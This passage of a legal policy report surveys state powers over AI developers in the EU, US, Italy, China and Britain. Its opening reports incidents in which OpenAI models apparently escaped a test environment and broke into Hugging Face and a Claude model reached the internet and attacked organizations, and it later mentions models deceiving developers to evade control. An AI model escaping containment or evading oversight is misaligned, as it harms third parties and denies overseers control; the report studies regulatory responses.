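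In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported another incident that summer, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. On September 11, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

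*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also described an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

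On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its most prominent cases so far, the Commission has therefore used only its mildest power, requesting information.

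Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that it is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. In the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Act exempts models created and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a company plans to sell hardly fits that description. A separate clause is more useful to the developers. It exempts testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in "real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test meets this description once the model breaks into a real company's systems. The developers could reply that the phrase refers to deliberate trials, not accidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment.

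Staffing is another limit. Christoph described the unit that supervises the most powerful models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

### Deleting models built on wrongly obtained data

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models. Its best-known case concerned Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. The company also kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts, and used photos from the app to develop its own face recognition technology.

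Everalbum paid no fine in its 2021 settlement, but it agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had extracted without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It had to delete the models within 90 days and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

The FTC has relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the agency order a company to stop them. In cases about children, it has also used the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. Deleting the model takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules, which deleting the data alone would not do.

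| Company | The FTC's complaint | What the company had to delete | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | It collected Facebook users' data by deception | The data and any algorithms that came from it | FTC decision; the bankrupt company offered no defense |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its app collected children's data without parents' consent | The data and any models built with it | Settlement in court, with a $1.5 million penalty |
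| Ring (2023) | Staff could watch customers' private videos, and the company used videos to train algorithms without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed | Settlement in court, with $5.8 million for refunds |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any algorithms built with them | Settlement in court, with a five-year ban on using such systems |

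None of these cases produced an appeals court ruling on whether the FTC can order a company to delete a model. The companies had little reason to fight for narrow models they could replace or do without, but a developer told to delete a leading language model would have much more reason to fight. It could cite a 1946 Supreme Court decision that an FTC remedy must be reasonably related to the unlawful practice. If wrongly obtained chats made up a thousandth of the training data, a judge might think that deleting the whole model went too far. The FTC could answer that nobody can reliably remove the influence of those chats from the weights, and that a developer should not profit from mixing them in.

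The FTC can also set aside its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 settlement that had barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews. President Trump had told the FTC in his AI Action Plan to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European privacy regulators can ban a company from using personal data, and Italy's regulator has done this to the companies behind several chatbots, starting with the AI companion Replika in February 2023. On March 30, 2023, the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, produced false information about people, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

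The regulator then offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions, and the service returned on April 28. OpenAI published more information about its use of personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. It did not have to delete or retrain the model. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

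In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the order did not remove the model from Italy, because DeepSeek had published the weights and people could still download them and run the model themselves.

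The regulator could bargain with OpenAI over its treatment of Italian users because the company wanted them back, but it had little leverage over DeepSeek. It did not order a change to the weights in either case, although privacy regulators may be able to. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, advised that they could order a developer to erase a model if it had been trained on unlawfully processed data and milder measures would not be enough.

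### What California and New York can order

State legislators in the United States have mostly chosen to require transparency from AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that they began to focus less on liability after SB 1047, a tougher California bill, proved controversial. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Under SB 53, large developers of the most powerful models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under both laws, a model deceiving its developer to evade control counts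 as an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Neither law lets officials approve a model, block its release, order retraining or demand the weights. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Both states can enforce a developer's commitments but mostly let the developer choose them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach.

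### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

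The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations to test models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

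The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike earlier drafts. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, could have overridden state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte co-led that version but has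 not joined the revised one. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor.

### How regulators' powers differ from defense powers

Regulators have mostly wanted more limits on models, unlike the Department of War, which wanted fewer limits on Claude. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, but it has no express power to make a model more obedient to officials. But regulators' aims can change. In December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when state laws requiring developers to alter a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. An administration could use the same reasoning to attack safeguards it considers biased. China's rules on model content show that a government can use regulation to serve its own political ends.

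Regulators are generally more open about their orders. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders, and the Italian regulator publishes its decisions. By contrast, a company that receives a surveillance directive must keep it secret, and Hegseth first threatened to use the Defense Production Act in a private meeting. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced the first information requests but did not name the companies. Articles 91 to 93 do not forbid a developer to reveal a request, so the developer could take its case to the public, as Anthropic did.

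Most of these regulators never hold the weights. The FTC orders companies to destroy a model and swear that they have done so, while the Italian regulator and the two states rely on documents, bans and fines. The Commission, by contrast, can demand access to the weights for an evaluation. Evaluators might examine them on the developer's own computers, but the procedural rules let the Commission specify the technical means and do not expressly rule out a copy. Even with a copy, the Commission could not use the model as its own, and it would need separate EU laws to secure supplies in a crisis.

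### Could officials use test access for other purposes?

If the Commission obtained a model's weights to test how well the model could attack computer networks, the Act should prevent it from lending them to a member state's intelligence agency. Officials may evaluate a model only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and they must state their purpose when they request access. The confidentiality rules in *Article 78* (Future of Life Institute) require them to protect trade secrets, request only data that is "strictly necessary", and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts must also keep what they learn confidential.

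These rules protect the weights better than they protect information about the model. The Commission and national authorities may still exchange information, issue warnings, and share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A report that a model is unusually good at finding flaws in a certain type of software could help an intelligence agency decide which model to demand under its country's laws.

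It would also be hard for a developer to prove misuse. The Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. That makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. But if an evaluator copied the weights without permission, the developer would lack the records most likely to reveal it.

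Congress would face the same problem if it passed the SAFE AI Act. The government's evaluators would study unreleased models closely and learn how their safeguards worked. Their regulator would be part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the rules for most industrial orders under the Defense Production Act. Unless Congress restricted what the evaluators could share, officials could use their findings to draft a much more precise order to remove those safeguards.

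## Powers of the Chinese state over AI developers

Chinese regulators check how a chatbot answers political questions before a company may offer it to the public, and a developer whose model fails has to change it. A published Chinese rule lists retraining as a remedy, whereas US courts have never decided whether the government can order a company to retrain a model. Several security laws also let Chinese officials demand help, data and equipment, but these laws are vaguer than the rules on content, and legal scholars disagree about how much they require.

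### Five laws on assistance

The broadest duty to assist comes from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support intelligence work according to law and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help, which Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, summarize as "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". Under Article 16, officers with the required papers may enter restricted places, question people, and inspect or take files and other items. Article 17 lets them use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return afterwards.

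The National Security Law is older and even more general. DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) begins with broad aims, such as defending the political system and ensuring the smooth progress of reform. Article 77 requires citizens and organizations to give necessary support to the police, security agencies and military.

Two laws apply more directly to technology companies. The Cybersecurity Law requires "network operators", including anyone who provides a service over a network, to give technical support to the police and the security agencies. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 moved this duty from Article 28 to Article 30. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when the same agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The National Defense Mobilization Law, which the legislature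 revised in August 2026, covers wars and other serious threats to the country.

| Law | Does it reach model weights? | Compensation | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Probably, as files or items that officers may take, but not as property they may requisition | For property losses | A warning or up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime |
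| National Security Law | It does not mention data or equipment in its duty to assist | For property losses | No specific penalty |
| Cybersecurity Law | Only indirectly, through the duty to give technical support | None stated | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, in the original text |
| Data Security Law | Yes, as data | None stated | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan, and up to 100,000 yuan for the staff responsible |
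| National Defense Mobilization Law | Probably, as software or data, and perhaps as civilian resources | For direct losses | Forced performance and possibly a fine, under the 2010 text |

The Data Security Law covers model weights most clearly, because it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. A trained model is an electronic file, so the developer could hardly claim that the law doesn't apply to it. The developer could argue that the agency didn't need the weights. If the police were investigating one user's chats, for example, the developer could supply those chats without the model. That argument would be much weaker if the agency wanted to know whether a model could help attack the power grid.

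The same law requires state bodies to use the data they collect only within their legal duties and to protect trade secrets. These rules meaningfully limit a city police department that takes a model as evidence in a fraud case, but they limit an intelligence agency much less, because its duties cover most of what it might want to do with a model.

The requisition power in Article 17 of the National Intelligence Law is less suitable for obtaining model weights. Officers might treat a developer's servers as communications equipment and borrow them, but they would have to return them and pay for their use. The article does not mention files. An officer who wanted to keep a copy of the weights would do better to rely on Article 16.

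The penalties are small for a large company, and the Data Security Law punishes some disclosures more heavily than refusals. Under Article 36, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Violators can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious, and the authorities can close the business. A Chinese developer could therefore face conflicting legal demands if the European Commission asked to inspect its weights under the EU's AI Act. It might offer to let evaluators examine a copy held in Europe, but sending that copy out of China could also require approval.

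Article 24 of the Data Security Law lets the state review any data processing that may affect national security, and makes the decision final. The article does not list what officials can order in a review. Training a model is a form of data processing, so officials could arguably use a review to stop a training project or attach conditions to it.

The amended Cybersecurity Law also has a new article on AI, Article 20, which commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and safety supervision. The article gives officials a reason to write further rules but does not itself let them demand anything from a developer.

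### A duty to obey, or a general clause?

Western governments often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as proof that a Chinese company must do whatever the intelligence agencies ask. Some specialists in Chinese law think these governments read too much into one sentence.

Within weeks of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) argued for a broad reading of it in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Earlier security laws had mostly required people to help stop foreign spies, but this one also required them to help China's own. Tanner pointed out that the law defines neither "intelligence" nor "obstruct", so an official could treat a simple failure to help as obstruction. The law gives no one a right to refuse. A company can complain if officers exceed their powers, but perhaps only to the agencies themselves, and the law describes no way to suspend a demand or sue.

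The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese citizens who work for American companies in China to assist intelligence efforts. If so, a foreign AI developer with an office in Beijing is exposed through its local staff, even if it keeps its model weights elsewhere. The US Supreme Court also relied on the duties that Chinese law places on TikTok's parent company when it upheld the law on the app's ownership in January 2025.

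Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who runs the translation site China Law Translate, is the best-known advocate of a narrower reading. In a 2024 essay he argued that people outside China misunderstand the law and overstate its importance. Article 7 is in the chapter of general principles, where Chinese statutes often set out broad civic duties. It requires help only "according to law", and Article 8 tells the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organizations. On this reading, an agency that wants something specific needs a more specific power, such as the power to inspect files.

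The wording gives this view some support. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work and does not mention people who merely fail to help. According to Tanner, a May 2017 draft gave "enterprises" and social groups a duty to assist, but the drafters later removed them. The final text still covers "organizations", though, which would normally include companies, and officers can also approach a company's employees as citizens. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a Canadian Security Intelligence Service paper, stresses that the law makes everyone responsible for state security, but even it notes that the agencies must act within their proper authority.

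The phrase "according to law" protects a company only if some other law sets a limit and somebody enforces it. The Data Security Law sets one by requiring agencies to go through "strict" approval procedures before they obtain data. But the approval comes from within the state security system, not from a judge, and the detailed rules may be secret, which would make it hard for a company to show that an officer broke them. Tanner expected that officials might circulate the intelligence law's implementing rules only internally.

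In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, argued for the narrower reading by sending the US Federal Communications Commission a Beijing law firm's opinion that Chinese law did not let the authorities force equipment makers to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion addressed the wrong question, because the law does little to restrain the Chinese state when it badly wants something from a company. Daum's essay makes the related point that repealing Article 7 would not make a company much safer if the government can put pressure on it without any statute.

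Public cases do little to settle the dispute, because there appears to be no published ruling in which a Chinese court punished a company for refusing a request under Article 7 or Article 14. The agencies may rarely make such requests, companies may always comply, or everyone involved may keep quiet because the law requires it. Secrecy rules have also become broader. NKK's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a Swedish report, describes a newer category of "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but might still cause harm if leaked. A company could reasonably fear that even mentioning a request would break the rules.

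Daum has the better reading of Article 7, since a statement of general principle is a poor basis for a specific order. However, this matters less for an AI developer than the debate suggests, because Article 14 gives intelligence agencies a specific power to demand assistance. Suppose the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, asks a developer in Hangzhou to train its coding model to leave a subtle flaw in software it writes for users abroad. Article 14 requires only that the help be for intelligence work, which the law doesn't define, whereas US surveillance law would tie any compelled help to a particular act of surveillance. The developer could object that the help isn't "necessary", but the ministry would decide that first, and its decision might be final.

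Narrower rules can give the state similar benefits with less dispute. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report security flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. A developer that used its model to find a flaw in its own software would have to report it. Officials could then learn of the flaw before most users had fixed it, without citing the National Intelligence Law.

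### The revised mobilization law

The National Defense Mobilization Law gives the state its clearest power to take a developer's property, and the legislature has just broadened the law. The revision has 82 articles in 14 chapters, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), and took effect on October 1, 2026. It is the first revision since the law took effect in 2010.

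China's new National Defense Mobilization Law, which takes effect on October 1, 2026, lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress order a full or partial mobilization (*《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, on the Communist Party website 党建网, 2026). The 2010 law required a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The new one adds "development interests", which might cover a foreign embargo on computer chips. If the threat is direct and the response cannot wait, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can act without the Standing Committee's order and report to it at the same time.

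OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish think tank, concludes that the revision of China's defense mobilization law, though not revolutionary, greatly increases the state's ability to mobilize technological and digital resources quickly. It also argues that the revision strengthens the Party's direct control and in practice removes state bodies from the decision. The Standing Committee still formally decides, but a developer cannot safely assume it would refuse a request from the Party leadership.

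The legislature made the law more relevant to AI late in the process. The April draft, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), called in one short clause for a system of data services for mobilization. The final version adds that the state will collect and use data closely related to mobilization. It also has a new Article 8, under which the state will apply advanced technology and build up mobilization forces in "emerging fields". In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, 佟 (2026) interviewed two Chinese scholars for a military newspaper. Xu Kui, of the National Defense University, counted AI among those fields. Li Weihai, of the China University of Political Science and Law, said mobilization now extended beyond people, goods and money to data, computing power and network protection.

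Once the state has ordered mobilization, Article 49 requires companies that supply technology, data or software for military research and production to serve those needs first, similar to a rated order under the US Defense Production Act. If a drone manufacturer used a developer's model to write its control software, the developer would have to serve the manufacturer before its other customers. The state compensates companies for direct economic losses from taking on military research, production or repair work. It is less clear that a company further back in the supply chain, such as the developer in this example, could claim for business it lost by turning away other customers.

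The chapter on civilian property in China's defense mobilization law could apply to model weights. The *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), which Lexis China marks as since revised, allowed the requisition of civilian resources when stockpiles could not meet the need in time. It defined these resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other goods that people use for production, services or daily life. A data center clearly qualifies, but weights are harder to classify because the Chinese word for goods normally means physical supplies.

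The revision changes the chapter's title from requisition to "expropriation and requisition". Under Chinese law, the state returns requisitioned property after temporary use, but expropriation transfers ownership. This matters for a model because returning a copy of the weights achieves nothing if the army keeps another. A power to expropriate suits permanent possession much better, provided that weights count as civilian resources at all.

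RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site drawing on the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported on the day the law took effect that the law probably also binds foreign companies operating in China. It also reported that data and software had been added to the emergency reserves. In the published text, that duty applies to companies with military research, production or repair tasks, which must stockpile the software and data those tasks require. A developer with such a task might have to keep a working copy of its model ready before any mobilization order.

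Compensation would probably be low, because the 2010 law covered direct economic losses when requisitioned property was damaged or could not be returned, and a developer would still have its original weights after the army copied them.

Some duties apply in peacetime. Companies must answer surveys of the country's mobilization potential truthfully and completely, so officials may already know how many chips a developer has and what its models can do. Under Articles 27 to 29, the government and the military also keep a list of important products that must have "defense functions". When a company designs a product on that list, civilian officials must consult the military about its requirements. If an AI model were on the list, the military could influence its training from the start. This would be closer to a power over training than anything in the US Defense Production Act.

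The revision also addresses the risk that a government seizes a model but loses the people who know how to improve it. According to Xu, the pool of reserve personnel now includes technical specialists who belong to the militia or have registered for military service. After a mobilization order, people scheduled for call-up need permission to leave the area where they are registered. A Chinese researcher in the reserve might therefore have to stay in the city and then report for duty, whereas an American researcher could resign from a seized company and join a competitor. The state would still have to get good work from an unwilling researcher.

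### Retraining by regulation

In peacetime, Chinese officials influence model behavior mostly through content rules. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It also covers matters that other countries regulate, such as discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

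Article 14 of the measures requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating and distributing it, correct the problem by measures "such as" further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The stricter April 2023 draft gave companies three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce the same content again. The final wording lets a company choose another remedy if it works, so a filter may sometimes be enough. Even so, a Chinese regulator that demands retraining can cite a specific rule, whereas the US Department of War would have to rely on a broad clause from 1950.

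A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. This is formally a filing, not a license, but in practice companies wait for it to go through before they launch, because the regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed. The lists included 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

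Companies test their models against a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps the same general approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, of which eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. It requires the company to prepare three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 general test questions, covering all 31 risks.
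- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer.
- At least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups.

For the assessment, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from the first set, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. It then draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every political question.

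In a hypothetical test against these limits, a developer's new chatbot gives acceptable answers to 870 of 1,000 general questions (87 percent) and refuses 276 of 300 forbidden questions (92 percent). Both rates are too low. It wrongly refuses only nine of 300 permitted questions (3 percent), so it passes that part of the test.

The developer reviews the failures and finds that the model answered many of the forbidden questions because they were phrased as requests for a short story or a history essay. It writes several thousand examples of such requests, paired with refusals, and trains the model on them. In the next test, 94 percent of the general answers are acceptable and the model refuses 98 percent of the forbidden questions. But it now also refuses 24 of the 300 permitted questions, or 8 percent, including a harmless one about how the national legislature works. The developer trains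 it again, this time adding ordinary political questions with approved answers. The model then passes the test, answering 93 percent of the general questions acceptably and refusing 96 percent of the forbidden questions and 4 percent of the permitted ones.

A model that refuses exactly 95 percent of all possible forbidden questions has only a slightly better than even chance of passing a test on a random sample of 300. If it refuses 97 percent, the chance rises to about 98 percent. A developer that wants to avoid repeating the assessment therefore has a reason to make its model refuse more often than the standard requires.

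Assessments are less predictable in practice. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were questioning models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company consulted its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. Meeting the numbers in the standard therefore seems necessary but not always sufficient to pass.

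A company can meet part of the standard without changing the model's weights. The standard also calls for a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which software can use to stop a question before it reaches the model. Filters often miss questions that avoid the obvious words, which is one reason to train the model to refuse as well. Retraining costs more, but it also affects copies of the model that run outside the company's own service.

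Under Article 19 of the measures, the regulator can also require companies to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labeling rules and how their algorithms work, and to provide technical and data support for inspections. The article does not mention model weights. A company that breaks the measures may have to suspend its service. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, failing to deal with banned content can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases, 20 times the highest fine for refusing data to a security agency.

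The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the army or an intelligence agency could commission a version without the political refusals, much as the US government bought Claude Gov with a looser usage policy.

### What a Chinese court can review

Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue over many official decisions, including fines, suspended licenses, the requisition or expropriation of property, and the amount of compensation for it. The courts examine whether the decision was lawful. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the decision, so a chatbot that a regulator has taken offline will usually stay offline during the case.

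Article 13 of the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing challenges to acts of state in national defense or foreign affairs, to rules that apply generally, or to decisions that a law makes final. A developer therefore could not sue to overturn a mobilization order or the generative AI measures themselves. It also could not challenge a security review under Article 24 of the Data Security Law, which makes the result final. The Supreme People's Court has separately excluded from judicial review the steps that police and security agencies take under express powers in the Criminal Procedure Law.

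The defense exclusion may be narrower than it looks. The court's 2018 interpretation describes acts of state as acts carried out in the name of the state by bodies such as the State Council, the Central Military Commission or the Defense Ministry. If a provincial government requisitioned a data center to carry out a mobilization order, the owner could argue that this was an ordinary administrative act and ask a court to review the compensation. A judge might agree to do so but refuse to question whether the data center was needed.

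For intelligence requests, the main controls are inside the agencies. The National Intelligence Law requires strict approval before officers use technical surveillance methods, and requires the agencies to supervise their own staff. Article 27 gives people a right to report abuses, requires the authorities to investigate promptly, and forbids retaliation. Article 25 provides for compensation when people lose property as a result of helping with intelligence work. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) has a similar provision for people who help catch spies. Both laws leave the amount to other state rules and do not provide for an independent judge to set it.

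These procedures might help a company with a modest complaint, such as an unpaid bill for borrowed equipment, but they would be much less useful to a company that objected to the purpose of a request. Its lawyers would also have to be careful, because, as Tanner noted, rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that the authorities consider a threat to national security. Anthropic could publicly call the US government's conduct unlawful and challenge it in two courts, but a Chinese developer that did the same over an intelligence request might break the law by describing the request.

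### Shares, passports and quiet requests

Officials with a seat on a company's board may not need to issue an order. In April 2021 an entity backed by state funds, including one linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot. The purchase gave the state-backed entity the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. People often call such holdings "golden shares" because they give the state more influence than their size suggests. A director can ask about a planned model before the company has trained it, and so before any test for public release. A single director cannot outvote the other two, but they may be reluctant to overrule someone who represents the state.

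Some AI developers also depend on public money. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes large language models, raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included state-owned firms in Hangzhou. Such investment is common in China and often has an ordinary economic purpose, such as attracting jobs to a city, but it also gives local officials a financial relationship they could use to seek favors.

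The government can also make it harder for skilled people to leave. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against traveling to the United States, out of concern that they might reveal confidential information or that American officials might detain them. According to other reports that month, DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such advice needs no legal basis, but the 2023 Counterespionage Law also allows the security authorities to temporarily bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if the trip might endanger national security or seriously harm national interests.

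That law also widened the definition of espionage. The NCSC notes that it now covers any documents, data, materials or items related to "national security interests", which the law does not define. A researcher who took unpublished training methods to a job in California could not be sure that this was legal.

Company leaders also know what happened to Alibaba. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks, the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market debut in history, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. They had genuine concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only reason. But the episode could still discourage executives from refusing an official's request.

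Informal pressure is easy to miss or overestimate because it leaves even fewer records than secret orders do. Chinese developers have their own commercial and patriotic reasons for working with the state, so their cooperation does not prove that anyone forced them.

### When the weights are already public

Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of many of their models. The government, like anyone else, can download these models, remove their safeguards and retrain them without needing a law that lets it seize them. In October 2025, Reuters reported on Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

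Once a model is published, its license is the only remaining limit on how it is used. The terms for some of DeepSeek's earlier models forbade military use "in any way". The company released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, a standard open-source license that does not restrict use. DeepSeek therefore voluntarily gave up the sort of contract term that Anthropic later fought to keep. Nothing public suggests that officials asked it to. The new license also made the model more attractive to ordinary businesses, which is enough to explain the change.

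Publishing a model's weights weakens the state's control over its content. People who ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers avoided the filters in the company's app, although the model still repeated official positions on some subjects because of its training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that answered questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Chinese regulators could have forced DeepSeek to change its own service, but they could not recall the copies that people had downloaded abroad.

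If the government wanted to seize something from a developer with open models, it would look for what the developer had not published, including models still in training, the data and code behind them, and records of failed experiments. It would also want the computers. Anyone can use a published model, but an agency needs many chips to serve it to thousands of analysts or to train a successor. Mobilization powers over data centers and computing capacity may therefore become more useful to the state than a power to take weights.

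The government could also stop developers from publishing the weights of advanced models by adding them to China's list of technologies restricted for export. In 2020, officials expanded that list to include algorithms that recommend content to users, which complicated the sale of TikTok. Restricting weights in the same way would leave developers with more unpublished technology that the state could demand from them.

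### The promised AI law

China has no single law on AI. The State Council included an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025, which referred more generally to legislation for the healthy development of AI. The government has instead relied on narrower measures that it can write and revise quickly, such as the rules for generative AI.

On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. The announcement gives officials no new powers. Life-cycle standards could apply to models that a company develops and uses only internally, which the 2023 interim measures do not cover. A statute could also replace the measures' flexible duty to correct a model with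 a firm power to order retraining, and could give developers a right of appeal. The Administrative Litigation Law would still bar courts from hearing defense matters unless the legislature amended it too.

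## Assistance notices and emergency powers in Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union

British and Australian officials can secretly order a company to change its systems so that it can help investigators later. The British and Australian laws specify who may receive an order, what it may require and who must approve it, whereas China's National Intelligence Law relies on a broad duty to assist. Canada and the EU rely more on court orders in individual cases. Britain, Australia, Canada and the EU also have emergency laws, which differ greatly in how much they let officials take.

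### Secret notices in Britain

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a secretary of state, usually the home secretary, give a "technical capability notice" to a postal or telecommunications operator. The notice ensures that the company can carry out warrants, for example by requiring it to keep a way of decrypting customers' files. It does not itself give anyone access to a customer's data.

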